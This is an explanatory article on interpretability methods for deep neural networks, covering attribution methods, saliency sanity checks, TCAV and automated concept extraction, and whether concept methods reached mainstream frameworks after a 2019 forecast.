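# Interpretability research for deep learning, and whether mainstream frameworks will adopt it

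## What does interpreting a deep network mean, and what were frameworks expected to adopt?

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a machine-learning model has learned and why it gives the outputs it does. Most of their work concerns deep neural networks, which are programs made of many layers of simple arithmetic. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are millions or even billions of numbers that training adjusts until the network fits a large set of examples. Organisations use such systems to score credit, support medical diagnoses and sort job applicants, and the people affected may reasonably ask why they got a particular answer.

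Anyone with the model file can read all of those numbers, which is why Rudner and Toner (2021) object to the term "black box" in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Researchers understand the arithmetic but struggle to connect the numbers to anything people care about, such as why a network mistook a cat for a dog. A linear model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling doesn't have this problem, because each variable has one multiplier, which shows how much an extra year changes the prediction. In a deep network, each parameter interacts with many others, and none belongs to a single variable.

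### Layers, activations and gradients

A network's input features are the elements it starts from, such as pixel values for an image classifier, words for a text model, or the columns of a table for a credit model. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list and passes that on. The number that one unit of a layer outputs for a given input is its activation. A layer's activations together form a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The last layer produces a score for each class, called a logit, and the software converts these scores into probabilities. Many networks also pass each unit's result through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

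The gradient of an output measures how fast that output would change if one of the numbers feeding into it changed slightly. Training relies on gradients with respect to the weights, so every deep learning framework (general software for building and running networks, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow) computes gradients automatically. Interpretability methods use the same feature to compute gradients with respect to the pixels or the activations of a middle layer. Many of these methods therefore need no new framework features.

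### Pixels, concepts and mechanisms

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "zebra". An explanation by input features, or attribution, scores each pixel for its influence on that output. An explanation by concepts starts from a property that people can name, such as "striped", and measures how much the zebra score depends on it. Researchers who study internal mechanisms look for the parts of the network that detect stripes and trace how later layers use the result. Their unit of analysis is the learned feature, a property that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space, whether or not people have a word for it. These approaches overlap, because concept methods must also take measurements from a middle layer.

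Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe interpretation as a translation between two vector spaces. The model's state is in a space whose axes are pixels and activations, while people think in one whose axes are concepts. An interpretation is a function from the model's space to the human one. Kim and colleagues accept that this function may leave parts of the model's state unexplained and will never cover every concept a person might have.

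Interpretability methods also differ in whether they explain a model after training or make it readable from the start. Post-hoc methods do the former and leave the model unchanged. The alternative is to build a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules, a small decision tree, or a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and computes its output from them alone. Lundberg and Lee (2017) remark in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple enough model is the model itself. A post-hoc method produces a second, simpler object that isn't guaranteed to match the model. Most disputes about attribution are about the faithfulness of this object, the degree to which it describes what the model computes, which someone has to establish separately.

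### How attribution methods work

The gradient saliency map is the oldest method in wide use for interpreting image classifiers. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced it to highlight the areas of an image that matter for a given class. The software computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel and displays the result as a picture that is brightest where a small change would move the score most. Such maps can be informative. For example, Rudner and Toner reproduce one in which a network recognises a sailboat partly from the ocean around it.

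A gradient only describes the immediate neighbourhood of the input, though, so it can fail to reflect a feature's influence. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Its output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so a saliency map assigns no influence to the only feature, although increasing it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

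Their remedy, integrated gradients, requires a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, for instance a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, adds up the gradients on the way, and multiplies by the distance each feature travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

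In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is one half. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the feature a score of 1, which is the whole change in output. The scores always add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough for one explanation.

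LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) uses no gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed it to work on any classifier that one can query (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016). For an image, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and records the classifier's output for each copy. It then fits a small linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. For text, LIME uses words instead of patches.

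Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages not used in training. The explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation revealed a flaw in the data that the accuracy figure did not show, and this is still one of the best examples of why attribution is useful.

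LIME's inventors described two of its limits. Selecting patches of an image cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone covers the whole image. A linear approximation also may not be faithful if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines a further problem, which is that each explanation depends on a random sample of copies and so has an uncertainty that users should not overlook.

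SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), Lundberg and Lee's method, scores each feature by its Shapley value, which cooperative game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players. Suppose a model returns 0 with no features, 4 with only feature A, 2 with only feature B, and 10 with both. A adds 4 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second. The Shapley value averages over all orders, so A's score is 6.

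| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4 | 6 |
| B, then A | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

A receives 6 and B receives 4, for a total of 10. Each gets what it contributes alone (4 for A, 2 for B) plus half of the extra 4 that appears only when they are together. A's Shapley value of 6 is more than A achieves alone (4) and less than the output would lose without A (8), so it is the wrong number for predicting what would happen if A were removed.

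With a set $F$ of features, the same average becomes a sum over every subset $S$ that leaves out feature $i$, where $f(S)$ is the model's output when it has only the features in $S$:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one term per feature, only Shapley values have three properties. The scores, plus a constant for the output with no features, sum to the model's output. A missing feature scores zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall. They also showed that LIME's linear fit yields exactly these values if its ad hoc weights are replaced with ones from a particular formula.

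The proof does not define what it means for a model to "have" only some features, and most models cannot run with gaps in the input. SHAP fills the gaps with an average over the values that the missing features might take. Exact averages are hard to compute, so practical versions often assume that the features are independent. When they are not, the software queries the model about combinations that rarely occur in reality. The number of feature subsets also doubles with every added feature, so the software must approximate for inputs as large as an image.

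Integrated gradients and Shapley values both rest on uniqueness proofs, but they can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, where the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attributes the whole increase to $x_1$, since $x_1$ is the smaller number along the whole path. The Shapley method attributes half to each variable, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed from their baseline values to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either answer is somewhat subjective. Each proof singles out one method given a list of desirable properties, but mathematics cannot settle which list fits a particular user's question.

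### Do the maps depend on the model?

For most images, nobody knows what the correct saliency map would be, so for years researchers judged saliency methods largely by whether the maps looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a weaker test that doesn't require knowing the correct map: a map meant to explain a model should change when the model does.

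They built two tests on this idea. In the first, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the map at each stage with the original. For Inception v3, a standard image classifier, this took 17 stages and left none of the trained weights. In the second, they shuffled all the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network has learned no real relation between images and labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

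The plain gradient passed, as did Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their gradients and adds them up into a coarse heat map. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals at each ReLU, produces crisper pictures, but they hardly changed even when every weight was random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's. Adebayo and colleagues found that these maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that uses no model or training. Viewers who see a bird's outline highlighted will readily believe that the network has found it.

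Integrated gradients and the simpler product of gradient and input gave mixed results. The outline of the bird stayed visible through many stages of randomisation, and similarity was high on measures that ignored the sign of the scores. With signs included, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline remained because both methods multiply something by the input, so the input's shape shows through whatever the other factor is.

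The result from Adebayo and colleagues was widely repeated, often overstated as the claim that saliency maps do not depend on the model. Later work has narrowed the claim further. An early reply, *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), modified the product of gradient and input so that the map goes almost blank when any layer of the network is random, while maps for the trained network stay about as good as before.

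Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, questioned the choice of task. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it and both be right. Their similarity therefore proves little about the method. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map had to differ between the two networks. In one, each picture joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both halves for the random network and only the relevant half for the trained one, so it passed the test, as did the plain gradient. They concluded that the original failures may be due more to the tasks than to the methods, and that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to tell methods apart.

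The scoring has problems too. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that a map of pure noise gets a nearly ideal score, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. Ordinary gradients in ReLU networks are rather noisy, which helps explain why they scored so well. Faithful maps, meanwhile, can lose marks. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either, even with random weights, so a faithful map leaves the lake dark before and after randomisation and scores worse because it hasn't changed. When Binder and colleagues blurred the regions each map marked as important and measured how the model's output changed, guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients, reversing the 2018 ranking. They also cite a follow-up study in which integrated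 gradients passes the check once the signs of its scores are taken into account.

Neither pair of critics disputes that an explanation should depend on the model, but the test is no longer used to rank methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, treats both checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for the task at hand. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the randomisation test's shortcomings and runs it as a complementary diagnostic, on which two of the paper's own new methods are the most sensitive to the weights. The theorem about noise makes this result weaker evidence than it sounds. A newer version of the test, which *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies to satellite and aerial images, measures how much more complex a map becomes when the whole network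 is random. This at least prevents pure noise from scoring well, since noise is equally complex whether the network is trained or random and would score about zero.

Recent re-runs cover larger and newer networks. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that maps from several methods degrade moderately to strongly under weight randomisation, both in convolutional networks and in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. The blanket claim that maps ignore the model therefore does not hold for these networks. In the same study, most gradient-based maps changed only slightly when the researchers scrambled the positions of the pixels, which is unexpected for maps meant to show location.

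*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares attribution methods across architectures and finds that several standard ones get worse on the newer designs. Its results also show how easy it can be to score well on a benchmark. One common score only requires the brightest point of the attribution map to fall inside a box around the object, and on the older ResNet-50 network eight of eleven methods reach at least 0.92. The box usually fills much of the centre of the image, so almost any compact central blob scores well. A stricter measure is the share of a map's weight that lies within the object's exact outline. Plain gradient maps score between 0.28 and 0.46 on this measure, depending on the network, compared with 0.18 for a random map, so they carry some information, but less than the box score suggests.

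### The forecast of 2019

The expectation that mainstream frameworks would adopt interpretability research arose amid dissatisfaction with explanations based on pixels. *This New Google Technique Help Us Understand How Neural Networks are Thinking*, published in July 2019 on KDnuggets, a website for data scientists, described the concept activation vector of Kim and colleagues at Google. This vector is a direction in a layer's activation space that separates examples of a concept from other examples, and a procedure called TCAV uses it to test how strongly a class depends on the concept. The article noted that the code was already on GitHub and, in its closing paragraph, said that readers could expect "to see some of these ideas adapted by mainstream deep learning frameworks."

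This modest forecast has no date, names no framework, and would be hard to prove wrong because it covers only "some of these ideas". "Adapted" may be a slip for "adopted", or it may mean that frameworks would adopt a modified version of the approach. Still, there were good reasons to believe the forecast in 2019.

Kim and colleagues intended TCAV to be added to models that people already had. Switching to an interpretable model requires an organisation to start again, which is expensive if it already runs a network that performs well. TCAV works on the finished network without retraining. It also lets the user choose which concepts to ask about, which a saliency map does not. To ask about stripes, the user collects pictures of striped things (Kim and colleagues got results with as few as 30 from a search engine). The concept need not be among the labels on which the network was trained.

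TCAV also returns a single number for all the images in a class. Kim and colleagues imagine saliency maps of two cats, with the ears brighter in one of them, and ask how important ears are to the prediction "cat". To answer that from saliency maps, someone would have to look through many pictures and form an impression, and local explanations of two images in the same class may even contradict each other.

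There was also a precedent in attribution, which had moved from papers into reusable software within a couple of years. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper pointed readers to a public code repository for SHAP, and in 2018 Adebayo and colleagues thanked PAIR, a Google team, for open-source implementations of the saliency methods they tested. Integrated gradients spread easily because it needs only a few calls to an operation that every framework has. Concept vectors need little more than that, just a layer's activations, a linear classifier and a gradient.

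Concept-based methods, unlike attribution, require a set of examples for every concept. A framework can ship the code, but somebody who knows the field has to supply the pictures of striped things, or of damaged blood vessels in the retina. The adoption of attribution methods is also a less encouraging precedent than it looks, because Adebayo and colleagues described some of the methods that failed their checks as widely deployed. Software spreads when it is convenient, and libraries could include guided backpropagation without anyone having shown that it was faithful.

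Two years later, Poduska (2021) described a field moving from "pixel influence" to concepts in *Trending Toward Concept Building*, a review on the blog of Domino Data Lab, which sells a data science platform to companies. He classed saliency maps, LIME and a version of SHAP for deep networks as pixel methods. Next came methods that extract concepts from a trained network, such as TCAV, and then networks designed around readable concepts from the start. Poduska thought there were signs that such networks might eventually predict more accurately too, which goes well beyond what KDnuggets had forecast.

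Poduska's case against pixels relied on the list of limitations that Kim and colleagues had drawn up, including the claim that random networks produce similar saliency maps. That claim no longer holds up well, for the reasons that Yona and Greenfeld and then Binder and colleagues gave. Their criticisms don't affect the complaints that a map covers one image at a time and doesn't let the user choose the concepts. Poduska added that none of the techniques would have any effect unless data scientists and their managers made explanation part of how they validate models. Rudner and Toner, writing in the same month, were much less hopeful. They doubted that anyone could say when, or even if, truly interpretable deep networks would arrive, and suggested that simpler models might be the best option wherever they were adequate.

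### Four degrees of adoption

Whether frameworks adopted concept methods depends on what counts as adoption, and different definitions give opposite answers. People usually mean one of four degrees of adoption.

1. Public code: someone has released a working implementation that others can download and run. TCAV had reached this point when KDnuggets made its forecast.
2. Inclusion in a framework's associated library: the developers of a framework, or a project closely tied to them, maintain the method in an interpretability library, which is separate software that computes explanations for models built in the framework. Captum plays this role for PyTorch.
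3. Support in a commercial platform: a vendor offers the method as a documented feature of a product, so that customers can use it without handling research code.
4. Routine use in decisions: an organisation applies the method as a matter of course, and the result can change what it does, for example whether it releases a model or turns down a loan.

The forecast concerns the second degree. It would be unfair to read it so strictly that it requires concept methods inside the core of PyTorch or TensorFlow, because attribution methods are also mostly in separate libraries. The degrees need not come in order. A hospital research group can rely on public code every week without any vendor's involvement, and a cloud provider can list a feature that almost no customer uses. Anyone can check the first three degrees in repositories and product documentation. Routine use mostly happens inside organisations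 that have no reason to publish it, so a lack of public examples is weaker evidence of absence than a missing entry in a library's documentation.

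## How does testing with concept activation vectors work?

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors, or CAVs) calculates whether shifting a network's activations slightly in a concept's direction would raise the score for a class. For the concept "striped" and the class "zebra", it does this for many zebra photographs and reports the share for which the zebra score would rise.

### From example images to a vector

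Kim and colleagues define a concept by its examples. For the concept "striped", the user collects a set $P_C$ of photographs of striped things and a set $N$ of random photographs. The software runs both sets through the network and records the activations of layer $l$, written $f_l(x)$ for an image $x$. It then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. In *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter on the method, Li suggests logistic regression or a support vector machine.

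A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose a layer has only two units, and training gives them the weights 0.6 and 0.8. The points where $0.6a_1 + 0.8a_2$ equals the threshold form a straight line, with most of the striped photographs on one side. The vector (0.6, 0.8), which is perpendicular to this line and points towards the striped side, is the CAV for "striped" in this layer, written $v_C^l$. A real layer may have thousands of units, so the boundary is a hyperplane, but the CAV is still the vector perpendicular to it, rescaled to length 1.

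The examples must show the concept in the kind of data the network takes as input. In Quanta Magazine's interview *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*, Kim gives "love" as an example of a concept that is hard to express in pictures. A CAV also captures whatever else the examples have in common. When Kim and colleagues trained one on photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the three highest-ranked pictures showed pinstripes, probably because executives wear suits.

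The linear classifier's accuracy on examples held back from training shows how well the layer separates the concept from other inputs. In Kim and colleagues' tests, accuracy for colours was high throughout the network, while accuracy for objects and people rose in the later layers. High accuracy shows only that the layer contains the information. A network could separate striped from plain images perfectly without using the difference to score zebras, so the method needs another step.

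### From the vector to a score

Let $h_{l,k}$ be the part of the network after layer $l$, which turns that layer's activations into the logit for class $k$. The sensitivity of the class to the concept, for one image $x$, is the rate at which this logit changes as the activations move along the CAV:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

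The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ points in the direction in which the logit rises fastest. Its product with the CAV is positive when the angle between the two is less than 90 degrees, and negative when the angle is greater. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images, $X_k$, for which the product is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x \in X_k} \mathbf{1}\bigl[S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\bigr]$$

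The term $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it does not.

With the CAV (0.6, 0.8) and four zebra photographs, the calculation could look like this:

| Zebra image | Gradient of the zebra logit | Derivative along the CAV |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 |
| B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
| C | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 |
| D | (0, 2) | 0 + 1.6 = 1.6 |

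Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the score is 0.75.

Only the signs of the derivatives count, so the score would still be 0.75 if D's derivative were 0.001 or C's were −20. Two concepts with equal scores may therefore differ greatly in their effect, and a score of 0.75 doesn't mean that stripes account for three quarters of the zebra logit. In a simplified account in Quanta Magazine, Kim described the score as the amount by which the probability of a cancer diagnosis rises, which blurs this point. The paper acknowledges that one could use a measure that includes magnitude.

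Captum's *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, a tutorial for PyTorch users, reports both a sign-based score and a magnitude for 50 zebra photographs. In one layer of the network, "striped" had the maximum sign-based score of 1.0 with each of two sets of random images, but its magnitude was 2.20 with one set and 1.08 with the other. The sign-based score doesn't show this dependence on the random images.

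Because the score relies on gradients, it also shares a weakness of plain saliency maps. If a photograph already has such clear stripes that adding more would not raise the zebra logit, the derivative is zero and the photograph lowers the concept's score.

### Testing against random directions

A linear classifier will produce a vector from any two sets of photographs, even if both are random. Suppose two random sets gave the direction (−0.6, 0.8). The derivatives for the four zebras would be −0.6, 0.1, 1.0 and 1.6, so this meaningless direction would also score 0.75.

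To guard against this, Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV, typically 500 times, with the same concept images and new random images each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, their null hypothesis. If it does not, they discard the concept for that layer. Because the test is two-sided, a concept can also pass with an average well below 0.5, which means that moving towards the concept usually lowers the class score.

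Li describes a variant that measures the scores of random directions instead of assuming they average 0.5. The user trains more CAVs with random photographs in place of the concept images, and the t-test compares their scores with the real concept's. Li recommends at least ten random sets, far fewer than the 500 runs in the paper.

Both tests are easy to pass. In an example that Li takes from the method's public code, "striped" and "zigzagged" both pass for the class "zebra", while "dotted" fails. Few people would call a zebra zigzagged, but the two textures look alike and their CAVs probably point in similar directions. Kim and colleagues therefore also use relative CAVs, for which the classifier separates striped images from dotted and meshed ones instead of from random photographs. A high score then means that moving towards stripes and away from those alternatives raises the logit, so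 the result depends on which alternatives the user includes.

### What the experiments found

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, Inception v3 and GoogLeNet. Many results matched common sense. Red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Other results revealed unintended associations. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and a racial category was relevant to "ping-pong ball", although neither race nor gender was among the training labels. For the class "dumbbell", "arms" was more important than the other concepts they tried, consistent with earlier visualisations that showed a dumbbell with an arm attached.

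Such findings are plausible, but nobody knows how much arms really matter to that network. To get closer to a known answer, Kim and colleagues built a dataset with three classes (zebra, cab and cucumber) and wrote a caption on each picture. They trained four networks, each on a version with a different share of wrong captions. In the version with no wrong captions, every cab picture carried the word "cab", so a network could learn to read the word, recognise the vehicle, or both.

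They then tested each network on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have relied on the picture, and if it fell, on the caption. For cabs, all four networks used the picture more than the caption, and the TCAV score for the picture concept was high. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score rose too. This is the best evidence in the paper that the score follows what a network does, though it comes from a few small networks and a choice between only two very different concepts. The paper acknowledges that accuracy without captions only approximates how much a network relies on the picture.

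The researchers used the same networks to test saliency maps with 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. Each worker judged one model in six tasks, which covered every combination of three classes and two saliency methods: integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image). In each task, the worker saw four images with their saliency maps, rated on ten-point scales how important the image and the caption were to the model, and stated how confident they were.

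Workers correctly judged from the maps which of the two mattered more in only 52% of cases, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one saliency method led them to the correct answer, the other did not. These results are a serious problem for anyone who reads such maps by eye. But they don't show that people understand TCAV better, because the workers never saw a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues compared people's readings of the maps with numbers taken directly from the software.

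In the medical case, a network graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness. The grades ran from level 0 (no disease) to level 4 (most advanced). Kim and colleagues tested the signs that doctors use for diagnosis, such as microaneurysms and scars from laser treatment. At level 4, the scores were high for the relevant signs and low for an irrelevant one. At level 1, the score was also fairly high for a type of aneurysm that is more typical of level 2. This fitted a known error, as the network often graded level 1 cases as level 2.

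The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight at level 1. This is a good example of how an expert could use the method to diagnose a problem. However, Kim and colleagues did not change the network and check whether the error went away, and they consulted only one doctor.

### Finding concepts automatically

TCAV can only test concepts that someone thinks of. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), Ghorbani, Zou, Kim and colleagues tried to remove this limit with ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which finds candidate concepts in a class's own images.

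ACE starts with 50 images of a class and cuts each one into patches of similar pixels at three levels of detail, with 15, 50 and 80 patches per image, or 7,250 patches per class. Large patches tend to capture whole objects, and small ones capture parts and textures. The software pads each patch with grey, enlarges it to the network's input size, and records its activations in a late layer of Inception v3.

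Next, k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, sorts the patches into 25 groups by the similarity of their activations. ACE keeps the 40 patches closest to the centre of each group and drops groups that are very small or come from only a few images. This should remove a patch of grass that appears in a single picture of a police van but keep asphalt, which appears in nearly all of the pictures. The software then uses each remaining group as a set of concept examples and computes an ordinary TCAV score for it.

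Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether the groups made sense to people. In one experiment, about 30 participants had to find the odd one out among six images. They succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with hand-labelled concepts. In another, 30 participants compared four patches of one concept with four random patches from the same class, and judged the concept patches more meaningful 95.6% of the time.

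Participants agreed less about what the concepts were. When they described each group in one word, 56% on average used the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". A group can therefore look consistent without having one clear meaning, and whoever reads the output still has to name it. Scores on the other tasks were high partly because ACE keeps only the most typical patches.

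To check that the concepts mattered to the network, Ghorbani and colleagues removed them from 1,000 new images. Without the five most important concepts, the network misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. They also pasted examples of each class's top four concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these jumbled images to the correct class, compared with the 0.1% expected by chance among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For those classes, the network evidently relies on textures and parts more than on their arrangement.

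ACE identified the players' jerseys, not the ball, as the most important concept for the basketball class. When Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training images, they found jerseys in 48. To discover this with TCAV, a user would have had to suspect the jerseys beforehand and collect pictures of them. Kim nevertheless told Quanta Magazine that medical experts usually prefer to bring their own list of concepts, and that the retinopathy doctor already had many hypotheses to test. An expert's list is suited to checking whether a model uses established medical knowledge, while automatic discovery is more likely to reveal an unexpected flaw.

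ACE sometimes discovers duplicate concepts, such as separate ones for wavy, calm and shiny sea, and it can only find concepts that occupy a patch of the image. Some of the concepts it found looked incoherent, but none of these ranked among the five most important for any class.

### Concepts by matrix factorisation

Clustering puts each patch in one group, even if the patch shows both a wheel and grass. Later methods describe a patch as a mixture. Suppose the direction for "wheel" is (1, 0, 2) and the direction for "grass" is (0, 3, 1). A patch with activations (2, 3, 5) then contains two units of wheel and one of grass, since 2 × (1, 0, 2) + (0, 3, 1) = (2, 3, 5). The software has to find both the directions and the amounts from the activations alone.

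ACE discards many patches, so users cannot tell how much of the network's behaviour its concepts cover. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) reworked ACE to measure this in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. They rebuild the activations from the concepts, feed the rebuilt activations into the rest of the network and measure how far the predictions change.

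They compared three ways of finding the directions: non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which allows no negative numbers; clustering; and principal component analysis (PCA), which makes all the directions perpendicular to one another. In a study, 157 participants had to match a highlighted part of an image to one of five concepts. For a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet, participants were right 74% of the time with NMF, 66% with clustering and 38% with PCA. NMF had the highest average in all three of their set-ups, but its lead over clustering was statistically significant in only one. PCA preserved the network's predictions best but was usually the hardest for people to understand.

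CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization), the method of Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, also uses NMF. It replaces ACE's patches with rectangular crops, because the grey padding might distort the activations. The activations of all the crops form a matrix $A$ with one row per crop, and the software looks for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - UW^{\mathsf{T}} \rVert_F^2$$

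Each column of $W$ is a concept direction, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one crop. The method requires non-negative activations, which ReLU guarantees. If a concept looks muddled, CRAFT repeats the factorisation in an earlier layer with the 10% of crops that contain the most of that concept. This may split it into clearer sub-concepts.

CRAFT also drops the TCAV score, on the grounds that gradients in large networks are noisy, and more so the further the layer is from the output. Instead, it multiplies the amounts in $U$ by random numbers between 0 and 1, passes the altered activations through the rest of the network, and records how the output $Y$ varies. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index, a measure from sensitivity analysis:

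$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Here $M_i$ is the random multiplier for concept $i$ and $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the others. The numerator is the average variance that remains when all multipliers except $M_i$ are fixed. Unlike the TCAV score, this index reflects the size of a concept's effect, including its interactions with other concepts. When Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance, the class score fell faster with this ranking than with TCAV's.

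In one CRAFT example, a network labels a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". An ordinary heat map shows only which pixels influenced the label, while CRAFT finds concepts that look like dirt and ski trousers, both common in training pictures of people with shovels.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's output on new images. They scaled the scores so that people who had seen no explanations scored 1.0. On a biased classifier that separates huskies from wolves, participants scored 1.53 with CRAFT, 1.15 with ACE, and 1.34 with Grad-CAM, the best of the attribution methods. On two species of fox, they scored 0.87 with CRAFT and 0.78 with ACE, both worse than with no explanation.

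Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that clustering, PCA and NMF all approximate the matrix of activations by a product of amounts and directions, and differ only in the constraints they impose. The table gives their measurements for ResNet-50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes. Lower is better in both numerical columns, and the last column shows how much the concepts change when the software extracts them from different subsets of the images.

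| Method | Constraint | Reconstruction error | Change between subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means (as in ACE) | Each crop has exactly one concept | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| PCA | Directions are perpendicular | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| NMF (as in CRAFT) | No negative numbers | 0.57 | 0.14 |

NMF reconstructs the activations almost as well as PCA, and its concepts are much more stable. The same framework covers sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned features from a large dictionary. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) extends it to concept bottleneck models, whose concepts come from people. New methods such as *FACE* (2025) still build on NMF with Sobol indices.

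These factorisations don't name the concepts they find. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses a multimodal language model to summarise what the highest-scoring images for each concept share. This saves labour, but the summary may be wrong even when the direction is sound. Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, start from words instead. A vision-language model proposes descriptions of an unlabelled image, and training rewards those that fit the image and distinguish it from others. These concepts are readable from the start, but they describe the images, whereas TCAV was designed to explain the activations of an existing classifier.

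## How far can concept scores be trusted?

A TCAV score depends only on the signs of the derivatives, so a small turn of the CAV can change it a lot. In the worked example, the vector (0.6, 0.8) gave a score of 0.75 because one of the four zebra photographs, image C, had a negative derivative (−0.2). Suppose a different set of random images turns the vector by about 13 degrees, to (0.4, 0.917), while the network and the zebra photographs stay the same. The derivative for image C becomes −0.4 + 0.46 = 0.06, and the score rises to 1.0.

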